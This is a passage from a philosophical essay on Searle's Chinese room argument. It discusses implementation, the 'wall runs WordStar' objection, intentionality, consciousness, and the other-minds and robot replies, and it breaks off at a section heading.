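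This is a good reply to anyone who expects numerals to have hidden powers. But Searle allows only for an abstract pattern or a particular material, and a third possibility is a pattern of causes that different materials can share. A knot holds a boat because of the way the rope passes over and under itself. A drawing of the knot holds nothing, yet the same knot works in rope, wire or a shoelace. Defenders of strong AI can say that what matters in a program is also a pattern of causes, which every machine running the program has and a printed copy lacks. Searle concedes that a symbol can cause the next step, and that is enough to produce such a pattern.

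The analogy with light doesn't show that a pattern of causes is enough for meaning. Maxwell had calculated that electromagnetic waves would travel at the speed of light, which was a strong reason to believe him, and in 1990 nobody had comparable evidence about meaning. The Churchlands accept that the premise about syntax may be true and deny only that Searle is in a position to know it.

### Recipes and cakes

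Dennett pointed out in 1987 that a program lying on a shelf can't cause anything, not even an addition. It has to be running. David Chalmers made a similar point with a parody of Searle's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. In outline it goes:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

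The conclusion is absurd, because people make cakes by following recipes. The first two lines are about a recipe on paper, and the last is about what happens when somebody follows it. Searle's argument likewise goes from what is true of a program to what is true of a machine running it.

The parody is less successful as a picture of strong AI. A cake's crumbliness depends on the flour and butter its recipe calls for, but a program doesn't list any ingredients, and according to strong AI any material will do as long as the right steps take place. Searle could therefore say that understanding, like crumbliness, needs the right ingredients. His opponents think it is more like addition, which any suitably organised machine can perform. In a separate article, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) says that it is neither implausible nor obvious that minds arise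 from causal organisation. Dennett went further, saying that programming is precisely what could give something a mind, but he thought it unlikely that the right programs would run on anything except a human brain.

Margaret Boden argued in 1988 that a program already has a "toehold in semantics" because it makes a machine do things. For example, a character in a program may switch a dot on the screen to red, and one might say that this is what the character means to the machine. John Haugeland went further, claiming that a processor must in some sense understand the commands it carries out. The idea that programs have meaning is most plausible for commands, because the machine does something in response to them. It is harder to extend to the Chinese word for "hamburger", since no hamburger appears when the program uses it.

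Boden's point helps describe the problem correctly. The operator looks at a symbol, recognises its shape and applies a rule. Nothing in a computer does this, since it contains only voltages that change other voltages. One could describe a toaster as turning 0s into 1s, if pale bread counts as 0 and brown bread as 1, but the encyclopedia remarks that this raises no philosophical problem about how the toaster makes breakfast. The toaster works through physical causes, and anyone who wants to show that a machine has meaning likewise has to appeal to causes rather than to the shapes of symbols.

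### Meaning from connections

According to conceptual role semantics, a symbol's meaning comes from its connections with other symbols in the same system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state that represents kiwis because it is linked to the states for "bird" and "flightless". The state for "flightless" in turn combines a negation with a state for flying under one's own power. Enough of these links form a kind of mental dictionary. Schank's approach was similar. He explained in 1978 that when he said SAM understood a story, he meant that it could link the events into a causal chain.

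The computer scientist William Rapaport has long defended a version of this view, which he calls "syntactic semantics". His example is Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months. In 1887 her teacher spelled the word "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other, and Keller realised that the word stood for what she felt. Signals from both hands reached her brain, so she was linking two things inside her. In *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down*, Rapaport (2018) argues that a computer can come to understand language in the same way. On his view, a word gets its meaning from links to concepts that the system also represents as symbols, so semantics is a special kind of syntax. Elsewhere he argues that implementation is a form of interpretation. Running a program, for instance, gives the written program a meaning in what the machine does.

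If this is right, the operator's ignorance is easy to explain. He connects hamburgers with buns, restaurants and lunch, but not with the Chinese characters he is copying. The program might link the characters for beef and bread, and he would never notice.

Searle would object that this only connects meaningless marks to other meaningless marks. The system of As and Bs suggests that he has a point, because its connections fit both odd numbers and negative ones. Adding more connections rules out some interpretations, but may still leave more than one. Suppose a large network uses L for "left" and R for "right", and records that most people's hearts are on the L side and that British drivers keep to the L side. The network would fit a mirror image of the Earth just as well, with L standing for "right". Jerome Wakefield defended computational theories of meaning against appeals to intuition,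 but thought that indeterminacy was a serious problem for them.

Defenders can accept a little indeterminacy, since a system might understand a great deal even if nothing inside it distinguished the Earth from its mirror image. Or they can add causal links between the symbols and things in the world. But those links are not part of the program, so defenders would have to give up the idea that the program is enough by itself. Keller's case may support this second answer better than it supports Rapaport's own, because the signals from her wet hand came from actual water.

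### The wall that runs WordStar

Searle originally argued that a computer has syntax but no semantics. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he argued that a computer doesn't have syntax in its own right either. He concluded that the claim that the brain is a digital computer "does not get up to the level of falsehood", because it has no clear sense.

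Searle started from the fact that a computer has no 0s and 1s inside it. Engineers decide to treat one voltage as 0 and another as 1, and they could have used something other than voltages. Block had described logic gates that worked with cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested a computer made of pigeons trained to peck. Searle remarked that nobody says you can make a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, whereas a computer only needs states that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s.

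But then almost anything is a computer. Searle said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure. A big enough wall, he added, would also be running any program that the brain might run.

Preston distinguishes two arguments here. The first is that saying the brain runs a program is trivial, because everything runs every program. The second is that whether something computes always depends on an observer. A rock might be shaped like a chair, but it only functions as a chair if somebody uses it as one. Searle thought that a natural process could similarly match the steps of a program, but would only be a computation if somebody treated it as one. He admitted that a stricter definition of computation could probably block the first argument, but didn't think it would affect the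 second.

### What the machine would have done

The usual reply to the first argument is that the wall fails the test that separates a calculator from a printed sum, because it wouldn't take the right steps on other inputs. Imagine a machine with two states, A and B, and a button that it checks once a minute. This is its entire program:

| Present state | Next state if the button is up | Next state if the button is down |
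|---|---|---|
| A | A | B |
| B | B | A |

Suppose that the machine is in state A at noon and that someone holds the button down for the next six minutes. The machine goes through the states ABABABA. During the same minutes, the molecules in a nearby wall go through seven different arrangements, w1 to w7. Anyone who wants to claim that the wall is running the program can count w1, w3, w5 and w7 as A, and w2, w4 and w6 as B. The wall has then gone through ABABABA too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1988, which used a machine without a button and was much more detailed than Searle's.

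Chalmers objects that this matches only a single run. If the person had let go of the button at three minutes past twelve, the machine would have stayed in B. The wall would still have gone on to w5, which counts as A, because it has nothing that works as a button. Philosophers call statements about what would have happened in other circumstances counterfactuals. The machine implements the program because every entry in the table is true of it, including those for inputs it didn't receive. Likewise, for a wall to run WordStar, something would have to count as pressing the Q key and reliably put the wall into the state that counts as a Q on the screen.

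Block and Haugeland gave similar replies in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haugeland added that a symbol must be something the system can write and later read, which rules out a chance pattern among molecules.

The condition is difficult to state exactly. Chalmers shows that anything containing a clock and a dial will implement every simple machine that has no inputs. Requiring inputs makes implementation harder but doesn't rule out false cases. For example, a program might work out whether each number it receives is prime and then print 0 whatever the answer. A device that always prints 0 would count as running this program if it also had a dial and a record of all the numbers it had received, which is absurd. Chalmers therefore requires that the program's states have several parts, that each part correspond to a separate region of the machine, and that the regions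 affect one another in the way the program specifies. A fake could still satisfy this by copying everything into every part at each step. With three parts, it would grow to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that his definition should exclude even this, and that he hasn't found the right way to do it.

Schweizer prefers the simpler account, under which a system performs a computation if its states can be paired with the program's states so that the changes match. He values its elegance and the fact that it adds nothing substantial to the mathematical theory of computation. But the account also implies that walls run word processors, and his reasons are too weak to justify accepting it.

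*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) raises a more serious difficulty, although it is about conscious experience, not meaning. Bishop imagines a robot that experiences red when it looks at a red square, because of the program it is running. The square never changes, so parts of the program are never used. Someone removes these parts one by one, until the robot can only go through a fixed series of states. Bishop finds it implausible that removing steps the robot never takes could make the experience fade. But if the reduced robot still experiences red, he argues, so does any physical system whose states someone can pair with the robot's, which would mean that experiences are everywhere.

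Even if Bishop is right about experience, unused abilities matter to understanding. Suppose two people say in French that the man did not eat the hamburger, but one of them speaks French and the other has memorised the sounds. Only the French speaker could also tell us who paid the bill. If someone removed every part of a program that one particular conversation didn't need, the system could no longer answer any other question, and we would lose the main reason to think it understood the conversation.

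### Labels and causes

Searle's second argument doesn't depend on the wall, and it is partly right. An electronic component might have two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage, with the output high only when both inputs are high. If high voltage counts as 1, the component computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage counts as 0, the same component computes OR, because the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Engineers choose which voltage counts as 1, and so which function the component computes.

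People don't choose how the component behaves, however. Its output is high only when both inputs are high, whatever anyone calls the voltages. Chalmers defines implementation by patterns of cause and effect like this one, so whether a machine implements a program is a matter of fact. He accepts that computation depends on observers in a weak sense, since most objects implement more than one program and people choose which to describe.

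Searle considered whether his opponents could drop 0s and 1s and talk only about distinct physical states and the changes between them. He thought this wouldn't help, because someone still has to give a state a computational role before it counts as computational. Rey replied that something can be independent of observers even if physics doesn't define it. Physics doesn't define parasites, for example, but tapeworms were parasites before there was anyone to study them.

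Chalmers's definition makes it reasonably clear what it would mean for a brain to run a particular program. If Searle says that such a pattern of causes isn't really syntax, computationalists can drop the word. They claim that the right pattern is enough for a mind, which may be false but isn't meaningless. Searle was also more cautious in The New York Review of Books, where he said only that nobody had yet given the question about the brain a clear sense.

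### Does the wall undermine the room?

Searle later argued that a computer's physical properties don't by themselves give it a syntax. He admitted that in 1980 he had assumed that a computer has a definite syntax, and he called this a mistake. He regarded this later argument as different from the Chinese room argument, which says that syntax doesn't by itself produce meaning, but as a natural extension of it.

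The two arguments are compatible, because Searle can say that a computer has no syntax of its own and that, even if it had, this wouldn't give it any meaning. He also has a reason to treat the room differently from the wall. Searle says that when a person consciously follows rules, the program is part of the system and explains what the person does, whereas an electronic computer only behaves as if it were following rules. So the operator can be running a definite program even if the wall is not.

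Even so, Searle can't use the wall to strengthen his argument from the room. The story is interesting because a man who understands no Chinese starts to run a program for Chinese and still understands none. If every large enough object runs every program, he may have been running this one before he opened the rulebook, and so may the wall beside him. A wall would then be a sufficient counterexample to strong AI, without the room. The story is useful as evidence only if the operator has to follow the right rules to run the program. The room does meet Chalmers's condition, since the operator would have followed the rules for any other question too.

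In Scientific American, also in 1990, Searle called strong AI unusual among theories of the mind because "it can be stated clearly" and refuted decisively. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that what counts as running a program is unclear without an observer. He could answer that users settle which program an ordinary computer is running, while brains have no users. But then, if strong AI were true, whether a machine had a mind would depend on how its users chose to describe it, which would be a much quicker argument against strong AI than the Chinese room.

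## What is it to understand, and must understanding be conscious?

Understanding a language involves several different things, and the operator lacks all of them in Chinese. He clearly doesn't understand Chinese, but because he lacks all of them, his case can't show which are essential to understanding. Searle came to think that understanding requires consciousness. He may be right, but the Chinese room doesn't support that view, so it needs a separate argument.

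### What the operator lacks

In 1980 Searle asked what he had when he read English that he didn't have when he handled Chinese symbols. He thought the obvious answer was that he knew what the English sentences meant. He then asked what this knowledge consists in, and replied that he was a certain kind of organism, whose brain could produce understanding. So he explained where he thought understanding comes from without explaining what it is.

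When people say that a woman understands the word "hamburger", they might have any of four things in mind:

1. She can use the word. She can order a hamburger, answer questions about one, and correct somebody who calls a hot dog a hamburger.
2. She has thoughts and wishes that are about hamburgers, and she connects the word with them.
3. She has the experience of understanding. The word doesn't strike her as mere noise, as it would strike somebody who knew no English.
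4. She knows that she understands it.

The feeling of understanding and the ability to use what one has heard or read normally go together, but each can occur without the other. A student may feel during a lecture that she is following everything, but be unable to answer a single question about it afterwards. Another student may be sure that he has failed a French listening test when he got every answer right. A driver who is busy talking may slow down for a road sign and have no memory of reading it.

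The operator can't use Chinese for any purpose of his own. If he gets thirsty, he doesn't know which symbols to use to ask for water. He has thoughts about hamburgers, but the Chinese word doesn't bring any of them to mind. The characters look like squiggles to him, and he knows he doesn't understand them. Searle stipulates that the system as a whole can answer questions in Chinese, but this doesn't settle whether the words bring anything to mind for the system or whether it has any experience of understanding them.

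| | The operator | The whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Can use Chinese | No | Yes, in conversation |
| Has thoughts about hamburgers that are connected with the Chinese word | No | Disputed |
| Has the experience of understanding Chinese | No | Disputed |
| Knows that it understands Chinese | No | Disputed |

The operator lacks several things that understanding might require, so his case can't show whether understanding requires experience. To find out, we would need something that could use Chinese and had thoughts about hamburgers, but had no experience of understanding. The system might be like that, but Searle and his critics disagree about whether it has any thoughts about hamburgers.

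### What makes a thought about something

Searle's account focuses on intentionality, the property of being about something. He counted beliefs, desires and intentions as intentional states, but not anxiety or depression that isn't about anything in particular. In his view, an intentional state has a content, a direction of fit and conditions of satisfaction.

A restaurant's paperwork can illustrate all three. A waitress writes "one hamburger" on an order slip, and later a cashier writes "one hamburger" on the bill. If the customer gets a salad, the mistake is the cook's, not the order slip's, and he has to change the food to match the slip. But if the bill says "one hamburger" and the customer ate a salad, the cashier has to change the bill. The same words have opposite directions of fit. A belief is like the bill, because it is supposed to match the world. A desire is like the order slip,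 because the world has to change if the two don't match.

The content of a belief is what someone believes, such as that the man ate the hamburger. A hope can have the same content. The conditions of satisfaction are what has to be the case for the belief to be true or the hope to be fulfilled. Here, the man has to have eaten the hamburger.

Searle noted in a footnote that understanding also implies success, since someone who gets a story wrong hasn't understood it. He set this aside because he was only asking whether the right kind of mental state is present at all. A learner who thinks the Chinese word for "hamburger" means "sandwich" has misunderstood the word, but she can be mistaken about it only because she connects it with something, which the operator doesn't do.

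The order slip and the bill are about hamburgers only because people use them that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. The waitress's thought that the customer wants a hamburger seems to be about a hamburger without anyone interpreting it, so it has original intentionality, which Searle also calls intrinsic.

Searle needed this distinction to answer some of his first critics, who pointed out that the symbols in the room are real Chinese writing and so have meanings whether or not the operator knows them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle replied that these meanings exist only in the minds of people who read Chinese, such as the native speakers outside. He took the same view of machines in general. He thought we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because we treat tools as extensions of our own purposes.

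Many philosophers accept the distinction between original and derived intentionality, including Jerry Fodor, who disagreed with Searle about much else. But accepting it doesn't settle which kind the room has. The fact that programmers supplied the rules doesn't show that the room's intentionality is derived, because a child's thoughts are her own even though she learns most of her words from her parents, who choose what to teach her. Searle has to say what makes intentionality original, and in his later work his answer increasingly involved consciousness.

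### Is all meaning borrowed?

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, denies that original intentionality exists. He holds that the right program running on a fast enough machine has the only kind of intentionality there is.

Dennett makes his main argument in the previous chapter of the same book. He imagines someone who wants to stay frozen until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry and protect the capsule. The robot has to look for energy, avoid danger and make plans that its designer couldn't foresee. Searle would have to say that its goals are only derived, because they come from the designer's wish to survive. Dennett thinks that if so, our goals are derived too, because natural selection shaped our brains in ways that helped our genes survive.

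Dennett also thinks that when we say what a system believes or wants, we are using a way of predicting what it will do. For example, we can predict many of a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to keep its queen. He thinks we do the same when we explain the behaviour of animals, other people and even ourselves.

An obvious difficulty with this is that treating a chess computer as though it wanted to keep its queen involves having a thought about the computer. If that thought is about the computer only because a second person interprets it that way, we need to ask what makes the second person's thought about anything, and so on without end. Searle insisted that interpretation always depends on the original intentionality of the interpreter.

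Dennett can stop this regress by appealing to evolution, because natural selection doesn't interpret anything. But then our thoughts have meaning without an interpreter, which is very nearly what Searle meant by calling their meaning original. The robot story shows that a state can have a history, and even a designer, and still belong fully to the system that has it, but it is less convincing as a proof that nothing has meaning in its own right.

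### Meaning and awareness of meaning

Dennett also accuses Searle of confusing the claim that handling symbols by their shapes can't give them meaning with the claim that it can't make anyone *conscious* of their meaning. He complains that Searle never considers whether there could be meaning without consciousness, and concludes that Searle's real subject is consciousness.

Searle had tried to rule out this reading in 1980. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, it prints "4", but he says it has no idea that "4" means 4. He adds that the symbols mean nothing to the computer, so it isn't just missing some extra information about their meaning. Searle therefore did distinguish between a symbol having a meaning and the computer knowing about it, and he denied that the computer's symbols had a meaning of their own.

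But he needed evidence for this, and the story's evidence is mainly the operator's awareness that the symbols mean nothing *to him*. If there could be meaning that nobody was conscious of, his report wouldn't show that there was none in the system. So Dennett's charge is unfair as an account of Searle's claim, but largely fair as a criticism of his evidence for it.

In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett said he had published seven criticisms of the argument, and complained that Searle had never answered several of them, including "Fast Thinking".

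### Searle's move to consciousness

The 1980 article is about understanding and intentionality and mentions consciousness only in passing. In a 1982 reply that Hauser quotes, Searle denied that understanding was "the name of a feeling or experience". But in 1992 he wrote that the mind consists of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, "right down to the ground". In 2010 he said he had shown years earlier that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality".

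Hauser finds it hard to see how these statements fit together. They may be compatible, because Searle seems to have held that an intentional state must at least be able to become conscious. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France, although she isn't thinking about it and feels nothing in particular. On Searle's view this counts as a belief because she could bring it to mind. Similarly, understanding could be something other than a special feeling, as long as whoever has it could become conscious of what the words mean.

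Even so, the room doesn't support the conclusion that Searle drew in 2010. The operator is conscious the whole time, so he can't be an example of something that runs the program without being conscious. Searle might try to get there in two steps:

1. Running the program is not sufficient for understanding.
2. Nothing can understand without being conscious.
3. Therefore running the program is not sufficient for consciousness.

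This inference is invalid because running the program might guarantee consciousness without guaranteeing understanding, even though nothing can understand without being conscious. Similarly, a concert ticket might guarantee that you get into the building without guaranteeing you a seat, even though nobody can have a seat without getting in.

The reverse argument, from consciousness to understanding, is valid. If running a program isn't sufficient for consciousness, and nothing can understand without being conscious, then running a program isn't sufficient for understanding. But the operator's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence for the first premise. Ned Block's nation of China thought experiment is more relevant because Block was asking about feeling, but it relies on our judgement of the whole crowd rather than on anyone's report.

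The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who doesn't link understanding to consciousness could hold that a program might understand language without being conscious, and that an elaborate robot might be about as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

### Could experience be the source of meaning?

Terence Horgan argued in 2013 that the real lesson of the Chinese room is that original intentionality requires conscious experience, and in particular experience that is already about something. His view belongs to a family of theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes as putting consciousness first. Rival theories base meaning on causes, information or the role a state plays in a system.

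Horgan and Tienson give the example of seeing a red pen on a table. The viewer sees the redness as the colour of an object at a certain distance from her, in a room with walls and a ceiling, rather than as a bare sensation that she then has to interpret. If they are right, an experience can be about something because of what it is like to have it, without anyone having to give it a meaning.

This would explain where borrowed meaning comes from. The basic idea, according to Kriegel's *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, is that intentionality first appears with a certain kind of experience and can then be "passed around" to things that have no experience. The waitress's thoughts would get their meaning from her experience, and the order slip from her thoughts. The symbols in the room would have only the meaning Chinese speakers had given them.

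The theory is easiest to believe for perception. It is much less clear what sort of experience could make a thought be about a tax refund, or about a man who left a restaurant without paying. Two people may have different images in mind, or none, and still think the same thing. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that experience could fix the content of a thought only if the two varied together in a certain way, and that Horgan and his colleagues haven't shown that they do. Bailey and Richards find no good reason to think that experience determines the content even of beliefs we form by looking at things.

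Hauser objects that experiences are no better than marks at fixing what they stand for. In the small system of As and Bs, the rules didn't settle whether A meant an even number or a positive one. Suppose that whoever applied the rules felt warm at every A and cold at every B. Those feelings wouldn't settle it either. Horgan could answer that warmth and cold are the wrong kind of experience, and that seeing a pen is different because the experience already presents an object. But then he would need to explain how an experience presents an object, which is very close to the question the theory was supposed to answer.

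Another difficulty is that experience might not match what a person can do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you correctly say 12, but you consciously experienced hearing a question about 10 and 14. If this happened every time and your answers were always right, it would be odd to insist that you had never understood a question about 5 and 7. The case is far-fetched, and a defender of Horgan might deny that it is possible, but it is a reason to doubt that experience alone determines what someone has understood.

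If Horgan is right, understanding and consciousness are linked in the way Searle wanted. Searle would still need to show that the system has no experiences, and we can't tell from Horgan's theory whether it has any.

### Understanding without knowing it

Hauser thinks the thought experiment is biased towards consciousness. We usually judge whether people understand Chinese by how they respond to it and what they tell us about themselves, and the two usually agree. Searle designed his story so that they conflict, because the answers are perfect but the operator says he doesn't understand. Hauser argues that we can side with the operator only if we already think a person's own awareness settles whether they understand. Functionalists don't think so, and neither do behaviourists, who explain the mind in terms of behaviour, so neither group can be expected to accept the result.

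People can know something without being aware of it. Most English speakers say "a big red bus", not "a red big bus", but few of them could state the rule. *Responding to Searle*, a page from a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a hypothetical person who plays chess under post-hypnotic suggestion and has no conscious knowledge of the rules. We might well say that he knows how to play, even if he denies it. Perhaps the operator likewise understands Chinese without realising it.

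The textbook rejects this defence of strong AI as "a hollow victory". Supporters of strong AI wanted to show that a computer could understand Chinese as Chinese speakers do. If the operator understands it only in a peculiar sense that leaves him unable to say what anything means, then a computer running the same program might understand it only in that sense too.

The hypnotised player can also use his knowledge of chess. When he sees that his opponent is attacking his queen, he moves it. Nothing the operator may have picked up unconsciously helps him use Chinese for his own purposes, so he lacks much more than the feeling of understanding. Hauser is right that not feeling that you understand doesn't prove that you don't, but we have other reasons to believe the operator when he says he doesn't understand Chinese.

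Hauser's objection is more effective when it concerns the system. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that a pocket calculator isn't conscious at all. This could mean either that it doesn't really calculate or that calculating doesn't require consciousness. Similarly, if everyone agreed that the system in the room had no experiences, some would conclude that it didn't understand Chinese, and others that understanding Chinese doesn't require experience. We can't tell from Searle's story which of them is right.

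Searle replied in 1988 that the story was meant to remind us that manipulating symbols is different from understanding a language, and that he wasn't relying on an intuition about whether he understood Chinese. If so, his argument depends on the premise about syntax rather than on what the operator reports.

### Is the dispute only about a word?

People who agree about what the system can do and how it works may seem to be arguing only about whether to call this "understanding". Steven Pinker takes this view in *How the Mind Works* (1997). He says that people hesitate to use the word unless certain typical conditions hold, and that nothing of scientific interest depends on whether they use it.

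Some of the disagreement is about what "understand" means. Searle could agree that Schank's program SAM linked the events of a story into a causal chain, which was all Schank had meant by understanding, and still deny that it understood anything in the ordinary sense. The psychologist Howard Gardner, who sided with Searle, thought people had "unduly stretched" the word by applying it to the room. Schank himself wrote in 2015 that no computer can understand what you tell it.

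But the argument is about more than a word. Whether a system has any experiences is a question of fact, even if we can't answer it. Whether its symbols are about hamburgers when nobody is there to interpret them also seems to be a real question, although Dennett would disagree. To show that intuitions are unreliable, Pinker himself mentions a science fiction story in which aliens discover that human heads are full of meat and refuse to believe that humans can think. But if the aliens are wrong, they are wrong about us, not about how to use the word "think".

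Searle also tried to avoid a dispute over words by specifying what he was denying. He said that if computers understood stories only in the way an automatic door understands instructions from its photoelectric cell, the question "would not be worth discussing". He preferred to discuss the claim, made by the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in 1963, that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as human beings. That claim may be false, and using the word "understand" differently would not make it true.

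Searle also insisted that the computer's understanding was zero, not just slight. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the operator must understand a little Chinese by now. It works less well when applied to the whole system, because understanding may vary in more than one way. The system is very good at holding a conversation but perhaps has no conscious experience. We can call its understanding zero only if experience is essential or if the ability to converse doesn't count at all. We also say that toddlers and dogs understand some of what we tell them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this is a claim about their hidden conscious states.

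In their 2002 article "A Chinese Room that Understands", Simon and his fellow AI researcher Eisenstadt separate two versions of strong AI. The logical version is that any program that passes the Turing test *must* understand, and they accept that Searle refuted it. The empirical version is that it is *possible* to program a computer so that it convincingly meets the ordinary standards for understanding. They argue that nobody can decide whether the empirical version is true without a definition of "understand" that provides a test.

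Simon and Eisenstadt base their own proposal on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between a word's intension and its extension. The extension of "hamburger" is all the hamburgers there are. Its intension is, roughly, the condition a thing must meet to count as one. They say that to understand a word is to use the right intension to pick out the right things. They examine three programs and conclude that the programs do this, having learned to associate words with things detected through the senses. They also think understanding is easier to establish in a machine than in a person, because we can look inside the machine and see exactly how it works.

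It is reasonable to ask for a test, and theirs is stricter than the Turing test. But a definition can't settle the argument by itself. Searle could grant that the three programs use intensions in this sense, and then ask whether that is all he has when he understands English. The test also depends on connections between words and things outside the computer, so a program that passed it would not have done so merely by being the right program. (Whether such connections could supply what the symbols lack is a separate question.)

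### How do we know that anyone understands?

Some people at Yale answered Searle with the other minds reply. They asked how he knew that other people understood Chinese, or anything else. He could only go by their behaviour, they said, so if a computer behaved just as well, he would have to say that it understood too.

Searle thought the other minds reply missed the point. He was asking what we are saying about other people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. He argued that we can't just mean that they carry out computations and produce answers, because he believed he had shown that both can happen without any understanding. He accused his critics of trying to "feign anesthesia", by which he meant pretending not to know that minds exist. In his view, people who study the mind have to assume that minds exist, just as physicists have to assume that physical objects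 do.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that understanding is just behaving in the right way, because we can have the same evidence for two claims when only one of them is true. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that whether a computer thinks is a question about other minds, so the reply is relevant to it. Assuming that there are minds doesn't tell us whether a particular machine has one, just as assuming that there are physical objects doesn't tell physicists whether a particular flash of light was one.

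Elsewhere in the article, Searle explained how he would decide whether something has mental states. He said we credit apes and dogs with them because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and because we can see that they are made of much the same stuff as we are, with eyes, noses and skin. He admitted that we would at first credit a sufficiently lifelike robot with mental states too, but said we would change our minds once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

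Finding out how something works can change what we should believe about it. Someone who hears a sonata through a wall will suppose that there is a pianist next door, until she looks in and finds a player piano. Its paper roll explains the music, so she no longer has a reason to suppose there is a pianist. But a complete account of what a person's neurons were doing would also explain the person's behaviour, and we would take it to show how the person thinks rather than to show that they have no thoughts. Discovering the robot's program counts against its having a mind only if programs can't be part of how a mind works, which is what Searle was trying to prove.

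Dennett asks what would follow if surgeons opened people's heads and found silicon chips. Searle allowed that they might find chips in his own head. He would then know that chips can produce intentionality, because he has it. But if they found chips in somebody else's head, he could learn nothing from her behaviour about whether she had a mind, even if the chips did everything that a brain does to control a body. Dennett then asks how Searle can be sure that left-handed people have minds, since their brains might only imitate the real thing.

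Searle can deal with the left-handed people because their brains are made of the same tissue as everyone else's and work in the same way. Such close similarity is a sensible guide, but it doesn't help with Searle's Martians, who are made of different stuff. He said that whether other materials could produce a mind is an empirical question, and Dennett reasonably complains that Searle never said how anyone might investigate it.

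### What would evolution select?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a related objection from biology. Searle says that a system could behave in every way as if it understood and yet understand nothing. But natural selection works on what animals do. A predator, mate or rival responds to behaviour, and can't tell real understanding from a perfect imitation. If understanding makes no difference to behaviour, creatures that understand have no advantage over creatures that don't, and it is a mystery why understanding evolved.

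Searle can answer that understanding may still do something in the creatures that have it, even if an imitation could produce the same behaviour by other means. Human blood carries oxygen with haemoglobin, while octopus blood uses a different, copper-based molecule. Haemoglobin still makes a difference to human beings, because our ancestors needed some way to carry oxygen and haemoglobin is the one that evolved. Similarly, our ancestors may have survived because they understood what was going on around them, even if some other mechanism could have kept them alive without any understanding.

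Searle's views on how the mind developed fit this answer quite well. In a 1983 passage that Hauser quotes, Searle says that perception and intentional action came first, that several species later developed beliefs and desires, and that language came very late. When an animal climbs a tree to avoid a leopard, Searle can say that it climbs because it sees the leopard and wants to get away, although a machine might climb the same tree without seeing or wanting anything.

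So the objection from evolution leaves Searle with a difficulty, though it doesn't refute him. He can say that understanding has effects in brains, but he also has to allow that something without understanding could behave in all the same ways. Nobody could then watch a new kind of machine, or talk to it, for long enough to find out whether it understood anything. They would need to know which features of the brain produce understanding, and whether the machine had them too.

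## Could cameras, limbs and learning give the symbols meaning?

Cameras, limbs and learning might give a computer's symbols meaning, and Searle's thought experiment doesn't rule this out. But anyone who relies on them to supply that meaning has given up the claim that a program alone is enough.

Searle heard this proposal at Yale and called it the robot reply. Its supporters would put the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The program would make the robot walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink, whereas Schank's program only took in and gave out strings of symbols.

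Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, cooked or eaten one, but the room has had no such contact with hamburgers. If someone outside asks for one in Chinese, the room can only send back a written answer. A robot could go to the kitchen, tell a hamburger from a salad, bring the hamburger back, and apologise if it was burned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Boden, Tim Crane, Dennett, Fodor, Harnad, Hans Moravec and Georges Rey have supported some version of the robot reply at one time or another.

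### What connects a word to a thing?

Around the time Searle was writing, many philosophers were coming to think that a word's meaning depends partly on its connections with things outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam argued for this in 1981 with the case of a brain in a vat. A computer feeds signals to the brain's nerves, giving the brain the experience of an ordinary life. The brain may think the words "perhaps I am a brain in a vat", but Putnam concluded that its words don't refer to brains or vats, because it has never had any contact with them.

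Dretske and Fodor looked for the connection that the brain in the vat lacks, starting from the idea that a state is about whatever reliably causes it. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton 2007) describes a strong form of this view, on which content is nothing more than causal or lawful relations between words or brain states and the world. If hamburgers in front of the robot's camera reliably put its computer into a certain state, and almost nothing else does, then on this view the state represents hamburgers, and nobody has to interpret it. Similarly, a photograph of Alan Turing is a picture of him even if everyone who sees it mistakes him for somebody else.

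This simple version has trouble explaining mistakes. If veggie burgers put the robot into the same state, perhaps the state just means "hamburger or veggie burger", and the robot is never wrong. Dretske and Ruth Millikan instead used a state's history to explain what it means. A failing heart still has the job of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Similarly, a state of a brain or a machine might have the job of indicating hamburgers because evolution selected it to do that or the system learned to use it that way. If the robot learned the state from a teacher who corrected it whenever it brought the wrong thing, then bringing a veggie burger is a mistake.

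The appeal to history has an odd consequence. If lightning struck a swamp and happened to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of you, this "Swampman" would have no beliefs on Dretske's theory, although he would say everything you would say. Like a perfect counterfeit banknote, he would have the wrong origin. Dretske thought that most machines were in the same position, and he agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add. But a machine that learns acquires a history, so his theory seems to allow that it could have real beliefs. It also implies that a robot that had learned about hamburgers could have thoughts about them while an exact copy, fresh from the factory, had none, which many people will find hard to believe.

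### Does the robot reply give up strong AI?

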